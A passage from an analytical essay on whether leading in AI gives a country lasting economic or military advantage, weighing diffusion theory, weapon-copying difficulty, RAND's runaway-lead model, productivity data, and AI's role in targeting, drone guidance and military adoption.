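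Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. New technology creates losers who may resist it, and the benefits can take a generation to arrive, long after the politicians who paid for the training have left office. Ding replies that dealing with these problems is the politicians' job, not his, and that his theory can at least help them avoid harmful policies. He does not address Wei and Solingen's question of whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back, which bears directly on the choice of suppliers. By Ding's reasoning, a country that used AI everywhere would grow richer even if it rented all of it from abroad.

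### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that the most advanced weapons have become too complex for followers to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The software of an American fighter grew from 1,000 lines of code in 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. International relations scholars often assume that followers have the advantage because they can let the leader pay for the mistakes and then copy what works. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was true of *Dreadnought* but is no longer true of the most advanced weapons.

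A follower now needs an arms industry almost as good as the leader's before it can use what it learns. Around the First World War, Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year, which no carmaker could do with a jet engine today. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

The knowledge has also become tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one of them gets a small fraction of what the group knows. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States forgot how to produce a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make it.

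Gilli and Gilli's modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States put into service in 2005. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also acquired the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia, and it had help from Russian and Israeli engineers. Its J-20 nevertheless entered service only in 2017. The aircraft was easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engine was weak even though China had spent about $22 billion on engines in five years. Copying was also expensive. Gilli and Gilli put the saving per aircraft at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they quote ($100 million to $120 million for a J-20, $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent.

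The J-20 has improved since they wrote. VietNamNet's *Siêu tiêm kích J-20A so găng F-22, F-35*, which names no sources, reports that an upgraded version with a powerful Chinese engine entered mass production in 2026. China is also testing newer designs, such as the J-36. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*, uses recent video to follow its continued refinement. Altman (2026), in *How China’s Stealth Technology Stacks Up*, asked Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, how these aircraft compare with American ones. Kendall thought American technology was generally more sophisticated and would stay so, but he was not certain that the Chinese aircraft were worse. If the engine report is right, the American lead was long but not permanent, since China needed about 21 years from the F-22's entry into service to fix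 the J-20's main weakness, compared with Germany's three to five.

Two cases cannot show that complexity alone made the difference. Germany in 1906 was a rich country with world-class steel and chemical industries. China was poor when it began its stealth programme in the late 1990s, and its aircraft makers knew mainly Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of China's delay must be due to these disadvantages. Gilli and Gilli counter that even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production a few years after stopping it.

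In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said political scientists usually object that a state can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. He replied that experience takes years to build, however much a government wants it, and his brother added that engineers and people in the arms industry largely agreed with them. Robert Farley's objection, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), is harder to answer. He accepts the argument for the most complex weapons but notes that many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, which worry governments a great deal. A follower may not need to copy a $13 billion aircraft carrier if it can sink one with missiles that cost about a million dollars each. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China would hardly be buying carriers and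 fighters itself if it believed missiles were enough. That is a fair point, but in the same interview he said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He was right that sophisticated drones are hard to build, but three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies came to depend on enormous numbers of simple, cheap ones.

### AI as a weapon and as a method

Ding and the Gillis can both be right, because they write about different kinds of technology. AI contains both kinds.

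Advanced chips and the machines that make them resemble jet engines. They require extreme precision, and only a few companies have the know-how, which took them decades to acquire. If the F-22 is a good guide, a lead in chipmaking could last ten or twenty years, even against a rival that spends heavily and is good at stealing technology.

A trained model is different because a thief gets the finished product, not a blueprint. Followers can also get by with a worse copy. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis observe that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, whereas millions of people use chatbots that make mistakes far more often. Training the next model takes experience, some of it tacit, but DeepSeek and others have repeatedly come within months of the frontier. So far, trained models have been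 much more like a method that spreads.

Using AI in weapons makes imitation difficult again. The Gillis expect that armed forces will have to invest in many disciplines and learn by trial and error before AI works reliably inside a larger system, and that greater autonomy will make weapons still harder to imitate. Consistent with this, Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe doubt that AI will bring a quick military benefit. According to the summary on Ding's page, they studied how electricity affected armed forces, and they expect a general-purpose technology to favour militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology.

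*Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new arms much faster than new productive technology. Buying rifles is easier than building a factory to make them, and reorganising an economy is harder still. A country may therefore have foreign AI in its army's drones years before its businesses gain much from AI, and without being able to build that AI itself.

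Together, the two theories imply that a lead in AI models would be short and a lead in chips long, and that most of the economic gain would go to countries that use AI widely, whoever invented it. They also give governments more reason to train engineers and keep them employed than to guard models, because both Ding and the Gillis argue that the advantage comes from the experience of thousands of people.

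AI could undermine both theories by making that shared premise false. The Gillis wrote in 2019 that machine learning could only complement human creativity and intuition, which was a reasonable view before language models could program. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems come to do most of the engineering, a country could acquire much of the necessary experience by copying an AI system. A follower could then build a jet engine or modernise its industry in far less time than the historical cases suggest. The leader could also move faster, and it would have more chips to run its AI systems on.

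## Would the economy of the leading country pull away from the others?

The countries that industrialised first became far richer than the rest, in what historians call the Great Divergence. The American government is openly seeking AI dominance, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will cause a second divergence. For that to happen, the leading economy would have to grow somewhat faster than the others for a long time, or much faster for a short time.

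### Growth gaps and head starts

If two economies start at equal size, and one uses AI to grow by 6 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the leader is 1.33 times as large as the follower after ten years and twice as large after about 24. If the leader instead grows by 30 percent a year, it is twice as large after about three years.

If the follower gets the same AI one year later and then grows just as fast, the leader stays permanently ahead by a fixed percentage. Its economy ends up 3 percent larger with 6 percent growth, and 26 percent larger with 30 percent growth. A head start of four months, which is closer to the American lead in models, would make it 1 percent or 8 percent larger. The date of the first breakthrough therefore matters much less than how much faster the leader grows afterward and for how long.

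Even a small difference in growth rates can put one country far ahead of another if it lasts for centuries. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. That change requires income per head to have grown only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in Britain than in Mali.

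### RAND's model of a lead that widens by itself

Sytsma built a model to find out when an economic lead would widen by itself and become a decisive economic advantage. A leading bloc and a following bloc compete in a world where AI can do any work that people do. The model tracks three gaps between them:

- *x*, the quality gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is how much more the leader's economy uses AI.
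- *h*, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run it.

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the two blocs are equal. The income gap, *y*, is *x* + *z* if investors respond quickly to new opportunities and hardware is plentiful. If investors respond slowly, the income gap opens later.

Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

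- change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *b* × *z*
- change in *z* = *c* × *x* + *d* × *z*
- change in *h* = *e* × *h* + *m* × *y*

The numbers *a*, *d* and *e* are normally negative and narrow the gaps, because the follower copies the leader's technology, adopts AI while the leader's own market fills up, and builds data centres. At −0.2, a gap halves in about three and a half years if nothing else affects it. The numbers *b*, *c* and *m* are positive and widen the gaps.

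Using AI gives the leader data and experience that improve the AI (*b*), and better AI is put to more uses (*c*). This loop makes the lead grow if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. If *a* and *d* are both −0.2, *a* × *d* is 0.04. The lead then fades if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, because their product is only 0.01. It grows if both are 0.3, for a product of 0.09, even though technology keeps leaking to the follower.

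In practice the leader soon runs short of chips or electricity. In the model, this shortage slows deployment, and because the leader learns only from AI that is running, *h* replaces *z* in the first equation. The leader also has more income than the follower to spend on relieving the shortage, so a second loop can start in which profits pay for infrastructure, which allows more learning, which raises profits. The lead now grows if *b* × *m* is larger than *a* × (*e* + *m*), where *m* measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

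Sytsma varies *m* from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to spending between about 0.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year on AI infrastructure and 10 percent, as in a major war. The lower figure reflects worldwide cloud spending in 2025. With *a* and *e* at −0.2 and *b* at the top of its range, the loop requires roughly 3 percent of GDP. The United States would reach that level if it alone spent the $1 trillion a year that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027. If *b* is only 0.2, the loop requires the full 10 percent. Nobody has measured *b*, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

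If AI speeds up AI research enough, *a* becomes positive, and a lead in quality helps the leader extend it. The model represents an intelligence explosion this way. The lead then grows for any values of the other numbers within Sytsma's ranges.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and drawing the unknown numbers at random from wide ranges. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded. In the rest, the lead was still growing slowly after 20 years, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer than the follower.

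This does not mean that the chance of a hundredfold gap is one in two. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so *a* is positive in about five eighths of the runs, which means they assume that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. The upper limit is partly guesswork, because it assumes that half of all software progress matters for the wider economy and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's speed-up. The results look very different when the runs are separated by the sign of *a*.

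| | Lead in quality feeds itself | Lead in quality leaks away |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Lead fades | None | 56% |
| Income gap reaches a hundredfold | 78% | 5% |

Extreme dominance, the model's most dramatic result, therefore follows largely from assuming an intelligence explosion. Without an explosion, such dominance is possible but rare. It happened in 82 runs, in 80 of them because income was reinvested in hardware. It also took longer, with Sytsma giving a median of about 14.5 years, compared with 10 years with an explosion.

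A longer head start made the leader's advantage larger but hardly affected whether it lasted. When investors responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, but the share of leads that faded stayed at about a fifth.

Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. In the harsher one, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to supplies for its data centres. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often the weak and strong versions of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

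| Policy at a fivefold income gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower started early. The other runs are weaker evidence, because there were only about 80 of them, acting forcefully made a large difference, and strong denial worked almost as well when the follower waited.

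The model does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict the rival's supplies. The poorer country would need a chokepoint, such as China's dominance in rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need. At present the leader is restricting the follower instead, as the United States is ahead in frontier AI and limits the chips that China can buy.

Several other assumptions in the model favour a runaway lead. AI replaces human labour completely and does what its operators want. The two blocs don't trade in goods or services, and no third country can help the follower. The equations are also linear, so a gap that starts growing never stops. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, some of these endless gaps would become large but finite. A decisive advantage remained possible when he made AI an imperfect substitute for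 people. The model shows that an economic lead could sustain itself under certain conditions, but not whether those conditions hold.

### AI's effect on productivity so far

Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist quoted by CFR, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Francesco Filippucci and three co-authors reach a much higher figure by combining the productivity gain on individual tasks, the share of tasks that AI can affect, and forecasts of how many firms will adopt it. Their work implies that AI would add about 1.3 percentage points to American growth each year, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a forecast that labour productivity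 will gain just under 1.5 points a year once most businesses have adopted generative AI. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points from how people use its own models, which it has an interest in presenting as useful.

In simulations to 2045 from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, an economy that uses AI agents, which carry out work on their own, grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year than one that limits AI to tools. RAND also says the economy with agents becomes nearly four times larger, but growing 3.8 points faster for 20 years would make it only about twice as large as the other. The fourfold figure may be a comparison with today's economy, or a few extreme runs may have raised the average.

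The next table applies four of these estimates to the two equal economies, on the unrealistic assumption that the leader gets the whole benefit while the follower gets none and keeps growing by 3 percent.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Leader's advantage after ten years | Time until leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points | Under 1% | Over 1,000 years |
| Filippucci and co-authors | 1.3 points | 13% | 55 years |
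| Anthropic | 1.8 points | 19% | 40 years |
| RAND, agents instead of tools | 3.8 points | 44% | 19 years |

Only the last of these would change the balance between two large countries within a generation, and in reality the follower would use AI too.

American productivity statistics do not yet show a clear effect from AI. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average annual growth of 2.2 percent since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But that faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released, and growth in the latest year was no higher than its average. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the improvement had started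 four or five years earlier and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show.

AI has had a more visible effect on spending. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively. It can also displace other investment, and home building shrank in the same quarter.

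European businesses still use AI too little for it to have a large economic effect. Most of the firms in the ECB's survey that used AI did so only infrequently (33 percent of all firms) or moderately (31 percent). Large firms used it more than small ones. Firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, which fits Ding's view that skills determine how quickly a technology spreads. Danish businesses are eight times as likely as Romanian ones to have adopted AI. CFR places both the United States and China among the world leaders in deployment. Private companies drive deployment in the United States, while the Chinese government explicitly pushes for rapid adoption.

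In software, where AI use is most advanced, finished work has grown less than the amount of code. At Anthropic, merged code rose eightfold, but staff put their productivity gain at only about fourfold. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes about 29 percent less time, so the team can release only about 40 percent more programs in the same period.

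### Who keeps the gains

A country can lead in AI while much of the benefit goes to foreigners. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a case in which American AI tells German workers how to make better products in their existing factories, which stay in Germany. If only one American company could sell such AI, it could charge almost as much as the advice was worth. If several companies competed, the price would fall and the German firms might keep most of the gain.

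Today's market for models is closer to the competitive case. American models received 93 percent of visits to major chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that CFR cites, but earlier that year DeepSeek had raised the Chinese share by 10 points, to 13 percent, in two months. That share later fell to about 6 percent. Users can therefore switch in either direction, and developers who are easy to replace cannot keep prices high for long. Visits understate Chinese use, because a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers never visits the developer's site.

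Chip makers are much harder to replace, and many of them, including TSMC, are outside the United States. Japan produces roughly 90 percent of certain chemicals that chip factories need. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, but CFR expects only about 28 percent of leading-edge production to be in the United States by 2032. Rainey reports that imports of chips and other AI goods held back American growth in the third quarter. Part of the money that America spends on its AI lead therefore goes to foreign suppliers.

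In the United States, owners seem to be gaining more than workers. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and that real hourly pay rose by only 1.0 percent over the year, about half as fast as productivity. AI is probably not the main cause. A study cited by Sytsma found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide had already fallen by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

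The reinvestment loop also depends on who keeps the gains from AI. Sytsma's two blocs do not trade, so all of the leader's income from AI comes from using it at home, and the follower gets nothing from the leader's products. If foreign users keep much of the value of American AI, their countries grow richer and can build more data centres of their own. Sytsma acknowledges that exports of AI-intensive products might benefit both sides.

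CFR argues that labour markets, public finances and supply chains will largely decide which countries benefit. American companies can cut or reassign staff quickly, so they may gain from AI sooner, but people who lose their jobs spend less and may vote for politicians who want to slow AI down. European labour laws make the gains slower and the disruption milder. Many rich countries already have large budget deficits, which makes retraining harder to fund. Supply chains can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. During the 2026 war with Iran, the blocking of the Strait of Hormuz raised energy and shipping costs and threatened the supply of Qatari helium, which chip makers use for cooling.

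China wants to double its income per head between 2020 and 2035, which requires growth of nearly 4.2 percent a year from 2026. Its workforce is shrinking, so even if AI works well there, it could do little more than keep growth from slowing.

CFR does not estimate how much each of these factors matters, so its argument cannot be used to rank countries, but it identifies conditions that Sytsma's model leaves out. The large job losses that would test the American labour market have not happened yet. Employment in computer systems design and related services has fallen by 5 percent since late 2022, but total American employment has grown by about 2.5 percent.

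### Full automation

People who expect much faster growth reply that all these figures come from a time when AI helps workers but cannot replace most of them. They have a point, because Filippucci's method starts from the gains AI brings on particular tasks, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of a system that could do every task. If machines did nine tenths of all work instantly and people still did the last tenth, output could rise at most tenfold, because people would still need time for their part. Once machines could do that part as well, this limit would disappear. Productivity might therefore look fairly ordinary until shortly before a huge rise, so the figures for 2026 neither rule out such a rise nor make it more likely.

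Forethought describes how full automation could let one country outgrow all the others. An economy with human-level AI and capable robots could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would then produce enough to build still more. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would pull away even if all countries had the same technology. Forethought admits that most economists do not expect human-level AI to accelerate growth much.

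Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70 percent, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying the American share itself would give more than 100 percent.

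Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn more by selling their AI abroad than by keeping it at home. Foreign factories would then build many of the new robots, and their owners could take the robots apart and copy them. A commenter in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because no person would know the secrets. Even if that protected the research, buyers could still copy robots that the leader had already sold.

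Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends today's controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The leader's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and accept lower income at first. With growth of 30 percent a year, it could recover that income quickly, but at the rates economists currently forecast, its income could stay lower for many years.

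## Does better AI win wars?

A lead of a few months in AI might matter more to armed forces than to economies, because a war can turn within weeks, while an economic lead takes years to matter. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI models, without restrictions on their use, to stay ahead of competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) call leadership in AI a force multiplier, meaning it makes the same troops and weapons more effective, but they offer little battlefield evidence.

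AI could add to military power mainly by finding and ranking targets, guiding cheap weapons, planning operations and supplies, and breaking into enemy computers. These jobs need different kinds of AI, and the best model on the market is useless for some of them.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines AI's effect on four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against delegated command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The report is mostly about how AI changes war for everyone, but it also warns the United States not to count on an unassailable first-mover advantage. According to the findings reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire under the same title, the United States should plan for sophisticated opponents who adapt.

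### Finding targets

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran. AI tools summarised intelligence, helped rank targets and built strike packages (the combination of aircraft and weapons for an attack), according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). One of these tools, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources.

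The total does not show how many of the targets AI suggested, or how many of those human analysts would have found without it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied aircraft hit roughly 20,000 aim points in about a month, by the US Air Force's count, without any comparable AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one target can have several aim points, but they suggest that bombing on this scale was possible without AI. In both wars the United States had thousands of precision weapons and could fly over much of the enemy's territory. A country with the same software but no control of the air would have had few ways to hit the targets it identified. The 13,000 strikes also did not keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

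There is better evidence from Gaza that AI produces more targets. For a 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample and found that about a tenth of the results were wrong, which would be about 3,700 people if the sample was typical. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack and said that analysts verified each target separately.

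If the officers are right, Lavender let the army choose targets far faster than its analysts could alone. But people decided how carefully to check the names and how many civilian deaths to accept. Israel also had complete control of the air and a large supply of American bombs, yet it was still fighting Hamas more than a year later.

Lavender was already in use in 2023 and relied on an older kind of machine learning than the models behind chatbots. A year-old model would do for this sort of work. A newer one probably makes fewer mistakes when it reads intercepted conversations or long reports, but poor data can mislead any model. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Good combat data is scarce, and leading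 in chatbots does not provide it. Iran reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that armed forces need a good enough model and a deep understanding of their data more than they need the latest model.

AI can also help the enemy hide. Burdette et al. expect armed forces to use it for elaborate deceptions, with decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, an account of the RAND report, gives a mathematical reason why this could work. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always solves large cases quickly. But approximate methods often work well on such problems, and a commander may need only a good guess, so this protects the enemy less than it seems to. Decoys could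 still be worth using, because each one costs much less than the missile that hits it.

### Cheap weapons in large numbers

RAND's boldest conclusion is that AI favours quantity over quality. A fighter without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. In an example from ScienceBlog, 300 jets fight 950 simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The drones win, according to a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War.

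Lanchester's square law gives a force's strength as the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The law applies only when everyone can fire at everyone else. In a series of duels, strength is lethality multiplied by the number of units, so the jets would win.

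| | 300 jets | 950 drones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can fire at everyone | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 1 × 950² = 902,500 | Drones |
| One-on-one duels | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 1 × 950 = 950 | Jets |

RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would. So 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 jets, and the side with the drones, which wins under the square law, would also spend a third less. Before AI, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more.

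By the same formula, a better model may add little in such a battle. If one country's AI makes each of its drones twice as lethal, the other can compensate with 41 percent more drones, because the square root of two is about 1.41. This supports RAND's view, but the square law tends to overstate the advantage of large forces. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that concentrating forces stops helping once more units no longer fit into the space. Hundreds of drones that have to cross an ocean, or arrive a few at a time, would fight something closer to a series of duels, where numbers matter less.

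The best evidence of what AI does inside a cheap weapon comes from Ukraine. Russian jammers cut the radio link between many Ukrainian drones and their pilots. With pixel-lock software, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target, such as a tank, while staying outside the range of the jamming, and marks the target in the camera image. The software then tracks those pixels from frame to frame and steers the drone towards the target without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At the middle of each range, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven.

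Frontier models contributed almost nothing to this large gain. More expensive weapons have used pixel-lock since the 1970s, according to Grossman and Goldman, and the difference now is the price. The software also has to run on a computer small enough for the drone to carry. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, used smuggled Nvidia modules of this kind. Ukraine and Russia have also avoided jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them.

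Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that cheap weapons and quick improvements gave Russia an advantage that more sophisticated Western programmes lacked. Trackers using public sources counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, the drones in those strikes cost at most $98 million, about as much as three American MQ-9 Reapers, and many of their targets were worth millions of dollars apiece. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit, but it had an incentive to publish successes and omit failures, and a hit may only damage a vehicle. The Reaper is also an odd comparison because it can be reused.

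Bumblebees, Ukrainian drones that use AI for the final attack, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, few compared with the two million or more drones that Ukraine said it built in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin* puts the hit rate of Ukraine's low-cost precision weapons above 80 percent, but such a figure combines the effects of AI, skilled pilots and good intelligence.

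The war in Ukraine also consumed enormous amounts of ordinary ammunition, and RAND found that artillery had delivered most of the firepower. Foreign aid mattered too. The British government says it delivered 10,000 drones in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025, and a tenfold increase in supply can do more than any likely improvement in the software. Both armies now have AI-guided drones, but neither has used them to win quickly.

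### Planning, supply and command

A newer language model could plausibly help land, sea and air forces most with planning, because staff officers mostly read, compare options and write orders. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says that AI now shortens decision-making from days to minutes, and recommends smaller headquarters built around AI agents. Logistics could also benefit, for example if software predicted which engines were about to fail.

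However, large time savings do not require frontier AI. In 2007 the US National Security Agency introduced Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq, a system that combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids. According to Grossman and Goldman, it got information to soldiers in hours or minutes instead of days or weeks. The gain came from putting the data in one place near the fighting. Faster planning also does not speed up the trucks that deliver ammunition.

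The best models may be unavailable when an army needs them most. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons or equipment that has to work without a connection. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none. A smaller, older model on a computer in a vehicle would then be more useful than a frontier model in a distant data centre. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* goes further and treats control of the radio spectrum as necessary for victory.

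Burdette et al. expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. They do not expect AI to let a single headquarters direct everything, or swarms of machines to decide for themselves. Each level of command has information the other lacks, such as what a unit sees at the front or what headquarters knows about reserves and plans. AI can help both levels think faster, but it cannot give them information that never reached them. This favours armed forces that already trust their junior officers, and that trust has little to do with who trains the best models.

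### Horowitz's theory of adoption

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, under which who gains from a new way of fighting depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. An innovation costs less if civilian industry already makes most of what it needs. It requires more change if armed forces have to promote different people or give up what they regard as their main task. Horowitz expects organisations to adapt more easily if they experiment a great deal, define their purpose broadly and are young enough not to have become rigid.

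| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads quickly, even to poor states | Benefits flexible forces, rich or poor |
| **Expensive** | Benefits rich states | Few can adopt it, so a lead can last |

Aircraft carriers belong in the bottom right corner. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy saw aircraft mainly as support for its battleships. The United States and Japan learned to use carriers as the main striking force of a fleet, which very few countries have managed since. Britain gained little from its early lead in the technology, and the American lead in using carriers has lasted about 80 years.

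Military uses of AI differ in how much they cost and how much organisational change they require. Pixel-lock is cheap and barely changes the drone pilot's job, so both sides in Ukraine soon had something like it. AI for planning is cheap to buy because civilian customers pay for most of the development, but a headquarters must reorganise its data and staff before it gains much. Large drone forces need commanders who accept losing many machines and officials who can buy new designs every few months. In a 2018 article, Horowitz concluded that if commercial companies drove AI's development, it would spread quickly and give the first country to adopt it only a limited advantage. He expected AI built purely for military use, such as battle-management software, to be harder to copy. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he discusses AI as a general-purpose technology that affects national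 power directly and indirectly.

The American Replicator programme shows how much the organisation matters. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China, and planned to spend about $1 billion on them over two budget years. By the deadline it had received hundreds, according to American press reports, which also described unreliable equipment and trouble getting different companies' drones to work together. American companies had the world's best AI models throughout, but that lead did not give the Pentagon a large drone force. Comparing Replicator with Ukraine is a little unfair, because a drone for the Pacific has to fly much farther and costs more.

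Ruzic blames American procurement, in which a defence programme typically takes five to ten years from idea to use, while the Lancet's makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks. He recommends judging weapons by the cost of each successful attack. His explanation fits Horowitz's theory better than his own title. Shortages can just as easily leave an army without weapons, and Ruzic says that other countries could not reproduce Ukraine's speed without a comparable war. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.

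This slowness weakens the case that a lead in models is decisive. Estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models three to seven months behind the American frontier, and The Cipher Brief calls a lead of this size nearly meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose an army needs three years to make full use of a new model, and its rival gets an equally good one after seven months. The rival can still overtake it by reorganising fast enough to make full use of its own model within the remaining 29 months. If both armies are equally slow, though, the leader stays seven months ahead.

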